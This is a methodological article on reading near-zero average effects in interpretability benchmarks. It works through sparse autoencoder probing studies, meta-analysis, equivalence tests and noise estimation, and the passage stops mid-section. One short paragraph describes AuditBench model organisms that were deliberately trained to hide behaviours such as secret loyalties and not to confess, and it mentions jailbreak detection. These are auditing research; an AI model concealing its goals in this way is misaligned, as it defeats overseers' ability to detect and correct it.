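# How to Read a Null Average in Interpretability Benchmarks: Heterogeneity, Moderators and Lessons from Replication

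## What an average effect near zero can mean

A null average is a mean difference between a method and a simpler alternative, taken over many tasks, that is close to zero or statistically indistinguishable from it. Null averages are common in interpretability, the branch of AI research that tries to explain what a trained model computes by examining its internals. A typical study runs one method and one baseline (the simpler alternative) on dozens of tasks and reports the mean difference. Very different sets of task results can produce a mean near zero. Readers tend to conclude that the method adds nothing, which may be right, but some sets of results support other conclusions.

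Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, tested sparse autoencoders, a popular method, on 113 datasets and found no average gain over ordinary baselines, although the method did better on occasional single datasets. Later results have been mixed. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) lists further comparisons in which simple supervised baselines did better, and raises doubts about the benchmarks themselves. In the same month, *Steering LLMs?* (2026) reported that sparse autoencoders can outperform simple baselines at steering a model's behaviour. We would expect such disagreement if the effect depends on the task, but noise could also produce it.

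### The methods

Most of these methods work on activations, the lists of numbers that a language model computes at each layer as it processes text. A probe is a small classifier, sometimes just a logistic regression, that takes activations as input and predicts some property of the text or of the model's state, such as whether a headline ran on a newspaper's front page. Probes are attractive partly because they are inexpensive to run. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) reports that they classify better than prompted language models at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost.

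A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a network that rewrites activations as a combination of features from a large learned dictionary, with only a few features active at a time. One of the SAEs Kantamneni and colleagues used has about 131,000 features, of which roughly 114 are active on an average token (a word or piece of a word). Researchers hope each feature corresponds to a concept a person could name. For example, one feature in this SAE responds to mentions of living rooms.

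A steering vector is a list of numbers that researchers add to a model's activations to push its behaviour in a chosen direction. To make one, they run the model on pairs of prompts that differ in the property of interest, such as honesty, and subtract one set of activations from the other.

Some benchmarks test these methods on model organisms, which are models that researchers have deliberately trained to have a known behaviour so that they can score how well a method finds it. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 model organisms covering 14 hidden behaviours, including excessive deference to the user and secret geopolitical loyalties, and trained them not to confess. An AI agent then tries to name each model's behaviour using one of several tools, so each model is in effect one task. These scores may not carry over to ordinary models. Wang, Bau and Wallace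 (2026), in *How to train your model organism*, found that the way researchers train the organism affects how well interpretability tools do on it.

### Effects, errors and two models of the average

The effect on a task is the method's score minus the baseline's score on that task. If the baseline gets 70% of the items right and the method gets 74%, the measured effect is +4 percentage points. The true effect is what the same comparison would give with unlimited test items and runs. The difference between the measured and true effects is sampling error, and the standard error is its typical size. A score of 50% has a standard error of 5 points on 100 items and 1 point on 2,500 items.

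A 95% confidence interval runs from 1.96 standard errors below the measured effect to 1.96 above it. If a study were repeated many times, about 95% of the intervals built this way would contain the true effect. If the interval excludes zero, researchers conventionally call the effect statistically significant.

A benchmark's mean can be steady even when its results on individual tasks are unreliable, because averaging cancels much of the error. In *InfoOrgBench* (2026), a benchmark of 150 tasks in which AI agents organise scattered information, three identical runs of one agent had mean scores within 0.4 points of each other, but the score on a single task differed by 5.9 points on average between two runs.

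Meta-analysis, the statistical combination of results from separate studies, provides tools for examining the variation behind such a mean. Karl Pearson pooled studies of typhoid inoculation in 1904, Gene Glass named the practice in 1976, and it is now routine in medicine. It suits benchmarks because each task is a small study that compares the same two methods on one set of items and produces one measured effect with one standard error.

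Deeks, Higgins and colleagues (2026), in *Analysing data and undertaking meta-analyses*, the chapter on the subject in the standard handbook for reviews of medical trials, describe most of its methods as variations on a weighted average. If task i has measured effect yᵢ and standard error SEᵢ, the usual choice is

M = Σ wᵢyᵢ / Σ wᵢ, with wᵢ = 1/SEᵢ²,

so that precise tasks count for more. What M means depends on an assumption about the true effects. Under the common-effect model every task has the same true effect, all the differences between results are sampling error, and M estimates that one number. Under the random-effects model the true effects differ from task to task and follow some distribution, usually a normal one, and M estimates its centre. The weights then include the variance between tasks as well as each task's own error, which makes them more equal and the interval around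 M wider. Language-model evaluation has already borrowed the idea: *Beyond statistical significance* (2025) splits the variance of multilingual benchmark scores into a part between languages and a part within them.

The random-effects model is usually the safer default for benchmarks, because there is little reason to think that a probe gains exactly as much on grammar as on sports trivia. Deeks and colleagues give no universal rule for choosing between the models, but they insist that analysts should not base the choice on a test for variation in the data.

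Heterogeneity is variation in the true effect between tasks, beyond what sampling error produces. A moderator is a property of the task, the target model or the way the method is run that changes the size of the effect. Both seem to be common in this field. *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2025) tested 36 datasets and found that how well steering works depends mainly on the dataset. A follow-up, *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026), suggests one possible moderator, since steering works better on datasets where the individual differences between activations point in similar directions. In AuditBench, tools that read or change a model's internals raised the agent's success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on models that had learned their behaviour from documents describing it, but made almost no difference on models that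 had learned from example conversations.

An old objection to meta-analysis is that it pools things that do not belong together. The psychologist Hans Eysenck dismissed an early meta-analysis of psychotherapy as "mega-silliness". Deeks and colleagues reply with the familiar comparison that mixing apples and oranges is a mistake for someone who cares about apples, but reasonable for someone with a question about fruit. A benchmark mean likewise describes the whole collection of tasks, whereas someone who wants to use a probe for one purpose needs to know how well it works for that purpose.

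### Four benchmarks with a mean of zero

The table gives invented results for four benchmarks of six tasks each, in percentage points. For simplicity, all tasks within a benchmark have the same standard error.

| Benchmark | Measured effects | Standard error per task | Mean | 95% interval, common-effect | 95% interval, random-effects |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat | +1, −1, 0, +1, −1, 0 | 1 | 0 | −0.8 to +0.8 | −0.8 to +0.8 |
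| Split | +11, +10, +9, −9, −10, −11 | 1 | 0 | −0.8 to +0.8 | −8.8 to +8.8 |
| Noisy | +16, −12, +6, −19, +15, −6 | 15 | 0 | −12.0 to +12.0 | −12.0 to +12.0 |
| Lopsided | 0, 0, 0, +9, +7, −16 | 1 | 0 | −0.8 to +0.8 | −7.0 to +7.0 |

The random-effects intervals use the simplest formula. With only six tasks, the spread is uncertain, and the adjustment Deeks and colleagues recommend for such cases would widen the split benchmark's interval to about −11.5 to +11.5.

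A forest plot shows the differences. Each task has its own row, with a square at the measured effect and a horizontal line for its confidence interval. Larger squares mark tasks with more weight in the mean. A vertical line marks zero, and a diamond at the bottom marks the mean, with its width showing the mean's confidence interval.

In the flat benchmark, the true effect is zero on all six tasks. The squares are close to the zero line, each interval is about four points wide and crosses the line, and the small diamond lies on it. The mean is a fair summary of the effect on each task in this benchmark.

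The split benchmark has true effects of +10 on three tasks and −10 on the other three. Its plot has two tight clusters, one on each side of zero, with short intervals that come nowhere near it. The diamond lies in the empty space between the clusters. Deeks and colleagues warn that a common-effect summary of varying effects may describe an effect that exists in no population, and that any average can mislead when effects differ in direction. A user who could tell in advance which cluster a new task belongs to could use the method on tasks in the right-hand cluster, gaining ten points over the baseline, and use the baseline on the rest.

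The noisy benchmark also has three positive and three negative results, and they are more scattered than those of the split benchmark (a standard deviation of about 14.5 points against 11). But each interval is nearly 60 points wide, and all six overlap and include zero. Sampling error alone is enough to explain the scatter. These results would be unsurprising if the true effect were zero on every task, +10 on every task, or +10 on three tasks and −10 on the other three. Readers need the standard errors to tell this benchmark apart from the split one.

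The lopsided benchmark is probably closer to what real ones look like. On three tasks the baseline already scores close to 100%, so the method can at best tie, and their squares sit on the zero line however good the method is. Two tasks show clear gains, but a 16-point loss on another, far out on the left, cancels both. Without that task the mean would be +3.2. Simply dropping it would be a mistake, since almost any task has some peculiarity that could serve as an excuse, and Deeks and colleagues advise against excluding studies because of their results. The loss needs an explanation, which might be a scoring bug or a real weakness. The tied tasks are also a concern, because scores near 100% have small standard errors, so a precision-weighted mean in a real analysis would give more weight to the tasks on which the method had no chance to help.

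### No evidence of an effect, and evidence of no useful effect

Neither the flat benchmark nor the noisy one has a significant mean, so a report that covered only significance would describe them in the same words. Altman and Bland (1995) criticized this habit in medicine in *Absence of evidence is not evidence of absence*. In one of their examples, a trial of two treatments for internal bleeding enrolled 100 patients, although its own sample size calculation called for 1,800. The confidence interval included differences in cure rate of up to 20 percentage points, but the investigators still declared the treatments equally effective. Another example was drugs that dissolve clots after a heart attack. Only five of 24 trials had found a significant benefit, but the pooled trials showed a 22% reduction in deaths.

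Psychologists also mistake a non-significant result for evidence of no effect. *Equivalence Tests* (Lakens, 2017) found the words "no effect" in 108 articles from one journal, and in almost all of them the only evidence for the claim was a non-significant test.

No statistical procedure can confirm that an effect is exactly zero. An analyst can, however, name the smallest effect that would matter and test whether the data rule out anything that large. This is an equivalence test. In its commonest form, two one-sided tests, the analyst sets bounds at −Δ and +Δ and computes

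Z_L = (M + Δ)/SE and Z_U = (M − Δ)/SE,

where SE is the standard error of the mean. If Z_L is above 1.645 and Z_U is below −1.645, the data reject effects beyond either bound at the 5% level. The equivalent rule is that the 90% confidence interval must fall wholly inside the bounds. (It is 90% because each of the two tests spends 5% on one side.)

Suppose that a gain of less than 3 points would not justify training an SAE. For the flat benchmark, the standard error of the mean is 0.41, the two test statistics are about +7.3 and −7.3, and the 90% interval runs from −0.7 to +0.7, which is good evidence that there is no useful average effect. For the noisy benchmark, the standard error is 6.1, the statistics are about +0.5 and −0.5, and the interval runs from −10.1 to +10.1. Lakens calls this outcome undetermined. A mean can also differ significantly from zero and still lie within the 3-point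 bounds, as a one-point gain would if measured on enough items.

The conclusion depends heavily on Δ, which has to be chosen before the results are seen. In *Making 'null effects' informative*, Harms and Lakens (2018) use a hypothetical trial of meditation for back pain. They set the bound at 9 millimetres on a 100-millimetre pain scale because that is roughly where patients begin to say they feel slightly better. Interpretability has no such agreed figure. Lakens suggests that in such cases researchers use the smallest effect their study has the resources to detect, but the bound then depends on the budget. For benchmarks, a bound based on the cost of running the method seems easier to defend. If the only question is whether the method beats the baseline by a useful margin, the test against the upper bound is enough.

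An equivalence test on the mean checks whether the average effect is near zero, not whether the effect on each task is. With the common-effect standard error, the split benchmark passes as easily as the flat one, although the method makes a difference of about ten points on every task. With six tasks, the random-effects standard error prevents this (the 90% interval is −7.4 to +7.4), but only because there are so few tasks. With 600 tasks in the same proportions, the random-effects interval would shrink to about −0.7 to +0.7 and the split benchmark would pass again. The interval measures uncertainty about the mean, so it can be very narrow even when the effects themselves differ widely. *Hypothesizing an effect size by considering individual variation* (2026) makes the general point that an average effect is hard to interpret, even in a clean randomised experiment, without considering how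 the effect varies across people and situations.

### The order of work

An analyst facing a null average should first define the effect by specifying the baseline, tasks and units. They should then measure the noise within each task, because otherwise a benchmark with real gains on some tasks and real losses on others looks the same as a noisy one. Next, they should estimate how much the true effect varies between tasks. If it varies a good deal, they can test explanations, giving most weight to those named before anyone saw the results, and check any apparent success on a family of tasks against new tasks of the same kind. After that, they can draw a conclusion and report every task's effect and standard error so that others can redo the analysis.

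## Choosing the effect, the baseline and the tasks

Pooled results depend on how researchers turn two scores into an effect, which baseline they subtract and which tasks they run. These choices can turn a loss into a gain on the same data. The SAE study by Kantamneni and colleagues illustrates this by reporting several versions of its comparison, including one that at first seemed to favour SAEs.

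### How the SAE study worked

The task in each of the 113 datasets is to answer a yes-or-no question about a text, such as whether a sentence is grammatical or a tweet is happy. Kantamneni and colleagues ran the texts through Gemma-2-9B, an open language model from Google, and took the activations at the last token. They trained five kinds of baseline probe directly on these activations: logistic regression, regression on principal components, nearest neighbours, boosted decision trees and a small neural network. They repeated the core experiments on Meta's Llama-3.1-8B.

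An SAE probe uses the same activations after the SAE has converted them into features. It keeps the 16 or 128 features whose average value differs most between the "yes" and "no" texts, and fits a logistic regression to them. If some feature already represents the concept, the probe should need less data and be more robust. The study therefore included difficult conditions as well as standard ones. It cut the training set to as few as two examples, made one class as rare as 5%, flipped up to half of the training labels, and, for eight datasets, changed the test texts, for example by translating them.

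The score is the AUC, the probability that a probe ranks a randomly chosen "yes" text above a randomly chosen "no" text. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect probe gives 1. Below, one point of AUC means 0.01.

### Adding a method to the toolkit

The study's main measure of the effect is the "quiver of arrows", in which each probing method is an arrow. On each dataset:

1. Train every baseline and compute its AUC on validation data kept out of training.
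2. Pick the baseline with the best validation AUC and record its AUC on the test data.
3. Do the same again with the SAE probes among the candidates.
4. Subtract the first test AUC from the second.

The validation step matters because picking the best of many SAE probes by their test scores would flatter SAEs.

Under standard conditions this procedure picked an SAE probe on 14 of the 113 datasets, and the mean test AUC fell slightly. On the other 99 the effect is exactly zero, because the procedure picks the same baseline whether or not SAE probes are available. To raise the overall mean by one point, SAE probes would have had to gain an average of about eight points on the 14. A method that is rarely picked is therefore almost certain to have a mean effect near zero. The mean is less informative than how often the procedure picked the method and how test AUC changed when it did.

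The effect can be negative because validation scores are noisy. Suppose an SAE probe beats logistic regression by 0.940 to 0.930 on validation data but loses by 0.910 to 0.925 on test data. The procedure picks the SAE probe, and the effect is −1.5 points. Kantamneni and colleagues acknowledge that entering several SAE probes makes this mistake more likely. They also broke ties in favour of SAE probes, which often decided the choice when training data were scarce and several methods had perfect validation scores. With scarce data or unbalanced classes, the procedure picked SAE probes on up to 40 datasets, but the average gain was still about zero. This is somewhat stronger evidence than the result under standard conditions, because more datasets could affect the mean.

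The quiver measures how much a practitioner who already has five baselines would gain by adding SAE probes, which is the right quantity for someone deciding whether an SAE is worth the effort. It doesn't show whether SAE probes ever win, because a probe that is better on the test data but narrowly loses on validation counts as zero gain. It also doesn't show how good SAE probes are on their own, because a method can add almost nothing to a toolkit that already contains an equally good one.

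A head-to-head comparison is better for those purposes, and SAE probes also did worse on average in every condition when the study compared them this way. For noisy labels and changed test texts, the study made only this comparison, because the validation data no longer resembled the test data. The effects in those two conditions are therefore defined differently from the quiver results, and averaging them together would mix two quantities.

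### Giving the baseline the same information

An earlier study by Bricken and colleagues had found a slight advantage for SAE probes on a single dataset. Their probes used every token of the text, taking each feature's highest value anywhere in it. Kantamneni and colleagues tried this on a random sample of their own datasets. (They give the sample size as 60, but their results table lists 46, and the win rates below match 1, 9 and 4 out of 46.)

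SAE probes that saw only the last token beat the last-token baseline on 2.2% of datasets. With features pooled over all tokens, they won on 19.6%. But the SAE probes now had the whole text to work with, while the baseline still had one token. Bricken and colleagues had pooled their baseline too, by taking the maximum of each raw activation dimension, but this works poorly, probably because a single dimension seldom has a meaning of its own. Kantamneni and colleagues instead built a baseline that learns which tokens to attend to. Its score is

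Σₜ aₜ (xₜ · v), where the weights aₜ are the softmax of xₜ · q over all tokens,

xₜ is the activation at token t, and q and v are learned vectors. The softmax makes the weights positive and makes them sum to one. When both sides could choose between pooled and last-token versions, the SAE win rate fell to 8.7%.

Four datasets from the results table show what happened. The SAE probe uses the denser of two SAEs, and effects are in AUC points.

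| Dataset | Last-token baseline | Pooled SAE probe | Attention baseline | Effect against last-token baseline | Effect against attention baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hate speech | 0.722 | 0.788 | 0.812 | +6.6 | −2.4 |
| Happy tweets | 0.787 | 0.853 | 0.851 | +6.6 | +0.2 |
| Places in Manhattan | 0.780 | 0.805 | 0.872 | +2.5 | −6.7 |
| Digestive diseases | 0.618 | 0.686 | 0.655 | +6.8 | +3.1 |

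A researcher who used only the last-token baseline could have reported four successes. The stronger attention baseline removes most of them, although it changes the mean only a little. Over all 46 listed datasets, the same SAE probe averages about 1.0 point below the last-token baseline and 1.6 points below the attention baseline. The digestive diseases result is still a success against the stronger baseline, but it would need checking on new data because it was picked out of 46 results.

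*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* later used attention probes as a baseline for detecting requests for help with cyberattacks. It credits Kantamneni and colleagues with introducing the single-head version.

Gallifant, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoder Features for Classifications and Transferability*, reached the opposite conclusion about SAEs. Their tasks were to detect jailbreaks (prompts meant to get round a model's safety training), harmful prompts and toxic text in several languages. They summed each SAE feature over all tokens, set the result to 1 if it was above 1 and to 0 otherwise, and trained a logistic regression on the full set of features. On multilingual toxicity, these probes scored about 0.85 to 0.90 on F1, a measure that combines precision and recall, against 0.80 to 0.85 for activation probes. The activation probes were again given only the last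 token. The ranking of SAE methods also depended on how the scores were summarised. In one comparison, the full set of SAE features reached the highest scores, but a small selection of features had the better average.

This mismatch may explain much of the disagreement, but nobody has shown that it does. Kantamneni and colleagues found that converting features to 0 or 1 made their probes worse, but they took maxima rather than sums and kept only 128 features, so this was not an exact replication. In *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, a survey of 138 studies, Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026) point out that both teams examined pooling, so pooling alone cannot account for the difference. They call for a matched study that fixes the model, layer, data, labels and tuning effort, and varies the pooling and the choice of features.

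Kantamneni and colleagues describe their result as one data point rather than a case against SAEs in general. They note that probing is only a proxy for usefulness and that even a perfect set of features might give a probe only a mild advantage. They also accept that more work on SAE probes might make them beat the baselines, but argue that baselines deserve the same amount of work. They used layer 20 because the baselines did best there, which favours the baselines, but they chose the SAEs and the number of features partly by test scores, which favours SAEs. The Llama results agreed overall with the Gemma results, but included a few clear wins for SAE probes that were not found with Gemma.

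Later comparisons mostly agree. *SynthSAEBench* (2026) uses artificial activations built from known features, so the correct answers are certain. Logistic regression on the activations reached a mean F1 of 0.974, compared with about 0.88 for the best SAE. In *SwordBench* (2026), which uses images of faces and skin lesions, logistic regression on SAE features did worse than ordinary linear probes.

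### Points, odds and standard deviations

Even with the baseline settled, the effect can have different units, and these can disagree about how much it varies. Suppose a method multiplies the odds of a correct answer by 1.5 on every task:

| Baseline accuracy | Method's accuracy | Effect in points | Log odds ratio | Share of errors removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 60% | +10.0 | 0.41 | 20% |
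| 90% | 93.1% | +3.1 | 0.41 | 31% |
| 98% | 98.7% | +0.7 | 0.41 | 33% |

The odds are the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong, and the log odds ratio is the logarithm of the ratio of the method's odds to the baseline's. The effect varies widely across the three tasks when measured in points, but is identical when measured as a log odds ratio. Ranking the tasks by the share of errors removed gives the opposite order from ranking them by points.

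The sign of a mean can depend on the scale too. If a method drops from 50% to 45% on one task and rises from 94% to 98% on another, the mean effect is −0.5 percentage points but +0.47 in log odds. Percentage points suit a reader who wants to know how many more answers will be right. Log odds are often better for asking whether a method works equally well on easy and hard tasks, but they are undefined at 0% and 100%. Scores at those extremes need a correction, and its size can affect the result.

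When tasks are scored differently, such as by ratings of steered text and by classification accuracy, analysts often use a standardised difference, which is the difference in scores divided by a standard deviation. A gain of 0.6 on a rating scale is 0.4 standard deviations if the standard deviation of the ratings is 1.5, but 1.2 if it is 0.5. A set of very similar test items can therefore make a method look more effective by reducing the standard deviation.

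AUC has a natural conversion. If a probe's outputs for the "yes" and "no" texts follow normal distributions with equal spread, the distance between their centres is

d = √2 Φ⁻¹(AUC)

standard deviations, where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal cumulative distribution. Going from 0.50 to 0.75 and going from 0.95 to 0.99 both add about 0.96 to d, although the first is a gain of 25 points and the second of only 4.

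In real data, changing the scale may remove only some of the variation. Lamsiyah and colleagues discuss an experiment in which Li and colleagues amplified the parts of Gemma-2-2B that process sentiment, then had the model classify film reviews using four prompt templates.

| Template | Baseline F1 | F1 with amplification | Gain in points | Share of gap to 100 closed | Change in log odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
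| 1 | 45.3 | 82.5 | 37.2 | 68% | 1.74 |
| 2 | 68.5 | 83.5 | 15.0 | 48% | 0.85 |
| 3 | 80.3 | 86.6 | 6.3 | 32% | 0.46 |
| 4 | 86.4 | 89.4 | 3.0 | 22% | 0.28 |

The largest gain is over twelve times the smallest when measured in points, about six times in log odds (a rough measure here, since F1 is not a simple proportion) and three times as a share of the gap. So amplification seems to help less with the better prompts, even allowing for their smaller room for improvement. Lamsiyah and colleagues caution that the experiment does not isolate the reason.

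### Ceilings and floors

Changing the scale does not help when the baseline is already perfect. In the table of 46 datasets, the last-token baseline has an AUC of 1.000 on 11, where an SAE probe can at best tie. The baseline's AUC is at least 0.995 on 19 datasets, including these 11.

Such tasks pull the mean effect towards zero, which can hide an average loss as well as a gain. The pooled SAE probe's mean effect against the last-token baseline is about −0.5 points on the 19 near-perfect datasets and −1.4 on the other 27, so the near-perfect datasets hide part of an average loss in this sample. An analyst who wants to exclude tasks with no room for improvement should identify them from validation scores or an earlier run. Using the same test scores that are used to calculate the effect would favour tasks on which the baseline was unlucky, making the method look better than it is.

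In some of these datasets, a probe can separate the classes using shortcuts unrelated to the concept. Kantamneni and colleagues found one SAE feature that separated the classes almost perfectly on four datasets, apparently by tracking text length. In a dataset of human and AI writing, the AI texts more often ended in a full stop and the human ones in a space. When a shortcut is enough, comparing two probes gives little evidence about which one captures the concept.

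Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, proposes a way to account for this. The floor is the score that simple properties of the input already allow, such as the letter combinations in a place name. The ceiling is the best score that the full input allows, and the headroom is the gap between them. The normalised score is

U = (probe's score − floor) / (ceiling − floor).

One of Garg's examples concerns scGPT, a model trained on gene activity in single cells. A probe for a gene-level quantity had an R² (the share of variance explained) of 0.81 on one dataset and 0.57 on another. But the floors were 0.60 and 0.13, so the probe recovered similar shares of the headroom, 57% and 52%.

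Garg also re-examined published probes from earlier work, which had reported that Llama-2 represents where places are. For New York City, letter combinations in the place names alone gave an R² of 0.33, while the published probes scored 0.22 and 0.36. Those scores cannot show that the model has a map of the city, because the names often contain a borough or a street number. (The Manhattan dataset in the SAE study comes from the same collection.) For places around the world, the probes recovered 63–77% of the headroom.

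Headroom matters for effects as well as for raw scores. In another experiment, Garg trained small transformers to carry out meta-analyses and probed their activations for a quantity they had to work out from the study results. Adding the activations to a simple baseline improved the R² by 0.58 on familiar data and by 0.31 on unfamiliar data. The headroom had also fallen, from 0.62 to 0.33, because the unfamiliar data contained less information about the answer. The method recovered about 95% of the headroom both times, so the smaller improvement doesn't mean it had stopped working.

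Dividing by headroom also has drawbacks. If the baseline scores 0.998 and the ceiling is 1, a difference of 0.001 is half the headroom, though it may be pure noise. The ceiling is also often unknown, and setting it too low inflates U. For the language-model probes, Garg mostly set it to 1 and compared the raw scores directly where headroom was small.

Wrong labels can keep even a perfectly accurate classifier from scoring 1. When Kantamneni and colleagues had three language models relabel 1,000 sentences from a standard grammar dataset, the models' majority vote disagreed with a quarter of the original labels. On the disputed sentences, a single SAE feature matched the new labels considerably better than the baseline did. Scoring against the original labels makes the feature look worse than the baseline on those sentences.

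At the other end of the scale, floor effects can produce a null that provides no evidence about SAEs. Flipping half of the training labels at random, as in the study's most extreme condition, leaves no information in the labels, so every probe should score about 0.5.

### What the tasks stand for

A benchmark can support conclusions about tasks in general only if its tasks represent some wider population, and most benchmarks do not define one. Kantamneni and colleagues originally gathered their datasets for other purposes, then discarded some and kept a mixture that included ones they expected to be hard. The mixture has good variety, but it is not a random sample from any population of tasks.

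The mix of tasks affects the average. Of the 113 datasets, 21 are about two-word phrases such as "living room" and "credit card". Seven of these are among the 46 in the table, and the last-token baseline scores at least 0.998 on all seven. Nearly a fifth of the benchmark belongs to one task family that probably has almost no headroom. If the benchmark had included 60 such phrases instead of 21, the average would have been different with the same SAEs.

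Other families could move the mean much further. On the three tweet datasets in the table (hate speech, happiness and sadness), the pooled SAE probe beats the last-token baseline by 5.6 points on average. On the three about people's occupations it loses by 8.0. Nine more datasets like the tweets would bring the overall mean from −1.0 to about +0.1, while nine more like the occupations would take it to about −2.1. (This example picks the families by their results, so it shows how the arithmetic works and is not evidence that SAEs suit tweets.)

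Some researchers deliberately choose easy tasks. In *Towards Unifying Interpretability and Control*, Bhalla, Srinivas and colleagues (2024) tested whether four interpretability methods could make a model mention ten simple topics, including coffee, chess and San Francisco. They used open-ended prompts that left room for any of the topics, and described the results as "a kind of upper bound". The methods were inconsistent and did worse than simply prompting the model. Failing on such easy tasks is more informative than succeeding would have been. Gallifant and colleagues chose their tasks for practical reasons. They wanted safety-related datasets with clear binary labels, several languages and permissive licences, and few were available. Their positive result may well hold for that kind of task but not for the mixture of 113.

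In a recent follow-up, the same method led to different conclusions on different benchmarks. In *Shaped SAEs*, Delafrooz Noroozi, Puranik and Madhow (2026) introduced a new kind of SAE and wrote that improved SAEs, including their own, had answered the earlier study's objections. Their SAE outperformed both existing SAEs and ordinary activations on SAEBench, a widely used set of SAE tests, but they describe the gains on the benchmark built from the 113 datasets as marginal. They also compared methods under a tight limit on the number of features a probe could use. That is a sensible test of whether an SAE packs information into a few features, but it does not show that an SAE probe beats the best unrestricted baseline. The claim that SAEs have overcome the objections seems premature.

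### How much each task counts

The last choice is how to weight the tasks. Equal weights give the average effect over the tasks in the benchmark. Precision weights (1/SEᵢ²) make the mean less noisy but can change which quantity it estimates. In the SAE study, the smallest test sets have about 100 examples and the average test set has 1,945. Other things being equal, the common-effect model would give a dataset of average size roughly 19 times the weight of one of the smallest, only because it has more labelled texts.

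The extra weight on scores near 100%, already a concern in the lopsided benchmark, can be just as large. With 1,000 test items, an accuracy of 70% has a standard error of 1.45 points and an accuracy of 99% has one of 0.31. If the standard errors of the effects differ in the same proportion, the second task gets 21 times the weight. Random-effects weights have the form

wᵢ = 1 / (SEᵢ² + τ²),

where τ (tau) is the standard deviation of the true effects between tasks. If τ is 3 points, the second task gets only about 1.2 times the weight of the first. These weights are therefore close to equal whenever the true effects vary much more than the noise.

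Neither scheme corrects for a family with too many tasks. One option is to average within each family and then across families, so that 21 phrase datasets together count as much as three tweet datasets. The families have to be chosen before seeing the results, since there are usually several reasonable ways to group tasks. Another option is to weight each family by how often a particular user meets that kind of task. A company screening user messages for abuse, for example, would give the "living room" task little weight. For a hand-picked benchmark with no defined population, equal weights by family are probably the best default, with equal weights by task as a check. If the two means differ noticeably, the average effect depends on how many datasets of each kind the benchmark includes.

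## Measuring the noise within each task

The spread of measured effects across tasks combines heterogeneity and sampling error. Their variances add, so an analyst can subtract the sampling variance from the total to find the heterogeneity. Suppose the measured effects have a standard deviation of 6 points across tasks, and each has a standard error of 5 points. Then

τ = √(6² − 5²) = √11 ≈ 3.3 points.

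This simple version assumes that all tasks have the same standard error. Underestimating it inflates τ. If the analyst had put the standard error at 2.5 points, τ would have come out at 5.5. Even if the true effects did not vary at all, the observed spread would be about 5 points, and the same mistake would give a τ of 4.3. Overestimating the standard error lowers τ, and an estimate of 6 points or more reduces it to zero.

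Mistakes of this size seem to be common. According to *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026), Messing found that the standard errors in typical language-model evaluation pipelines are 40 to 60% too small.

### Where the noise comes from

| Source | What changes on a rerun | How to estimate it |
|---|---|---|
| Test items | Which examples are in the test set | Calculate a standard error from the item scores |
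| Training seeds | The trained SAE, probe or steering vector | Retrain several times and take the standard deviation of the effect |
| Evaluation seeds | Random choices during scoring, such as which features to score | Score the same trained SAE several times |
| LLM judge | The judge's ratings of the same outputs | Have it judge the same outputs again, and compare a sample with human ratings to find any bias |
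| Pipeline settings | Arbitrary choices, such as the wording of a prompt | Rerun both method and baseline under each setting and take the standard deviation of the effect |

If the sources are independent, their variances add too. The standard error of 5 points above might combine 4 points from test items and 3 from training seeds, since √(4² + 3²) = 5. An analyst who counted only the test items would get a τ of √(36 − 16) = 4.5 points instead of 3.3. This mistake is easy to make because a single run is enough to calculate the noise from test items, while measuring the other sources requires reruns.

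Reruns on the same test items don't capture the noise from the choice of items, so the analyst has to add it. If each rerun uses fresh items, the standard deviation between reruns already includes it. A handful of reruns also gives only a rough estimate. With five, the true standard deviation could be anywhere from 0.6 to 2.9 times the estimated one. If the noise is about equally large on every task, averaging the variances across tasks makes the estimate much more precise, and three runs on each of 50 tasks give a fairly precise figure.

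### Comparing the two methods item by item

The method and the baseline normally answer the same test items, and the standard error should take advantage of this. Let dᵢ be the method's score on item i minus the baseline's, and d̄ the mean of these differences over n items. The paired standard error is

SE = √( Σ (dᵢ − d̄)² / (n(n − 1)) ).

The formula is old, but Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, still had to argue for it at a time when most language-model evaluations came without any error bars. An equivalent form shows why pairing matters:

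SE² = SE_M² + SE_B² − 2r · SE_M · SE_B,

where SE_M and SE_B are the standard errors of the method's and the baseline's scores, and r is the correlation between their scores on individual items. Items that are hard for one are usually hard for the other, so r is positive and the shared difficulty cancels. If the two standard errors are equal, a correlation of 0.5 halves the variance. (Miller's worked example puts the saving at a third, which looks like an arithmetic slip.)

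Suppose the baseline gets 700 of 1,000 items right and the method gets 740. Treating the two scores as independent gives a standard error of 2.0 points. But if the method corrects 70 of the baseline's mistakes and makes 30 new ones, the two differ on only 100 items, and the paired standard error is 1.0 point. The four-point gain is then four standard errors from zero instead of two. The choice also affects the estimate of heterogeneity. If the effects on many such tasks had an observed spread of 2 points, the estimate of τ would be zero with the unpaired standard errors and 1.7 points with the paired ones.

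AUC is not an average over items, so the formula does not apply to it directly. The usual solution is a bootstrap, which draws a new test set at random from the old one, with replacement, computes both AUCs on it, and repeats this a few thousand times. The standard deviation of the difference between the two AUCs across these test sets is the paired standard error.

Methods that make a model generate text, such as steering, have a further source of noise, because the model may answer the same question differently each time. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) separates this prediction noise from data noise, which comes from having a finite set of questions. Sampling several answers per question reduces only the prediction noise. In one of Miller's examples, the model's chance of answering correctly is spread evenly from 0 to 1 across the questions. A second answer to each question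 then cuts the variance of the model's mean score by a third, and even unlimited answers cut it by only two thirds. Miller advises against reducing the noise by lowering the sampling temperature, which controls how random the answers are. Lowering it changes the model's behaviour and can increase the variance between questions, because the model may come to always get right, or always get wrong, questions it used to get right half the time. In one of Miller's examples, this variance triples.

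### Related items and small test sets

The paired formula assumes that the items are independent. Often they come in clusters, such as several questions about one passage, or one request in many wordings. If the method happens to suit a passage, it gains on all the questions about it together. The clustered version of the formula first adds up the deviations within each cluster c and only then squares them:

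SE = (1/n) √( Σ_c ( Σ_{i in c} (dᵢ − d̄) )² ).

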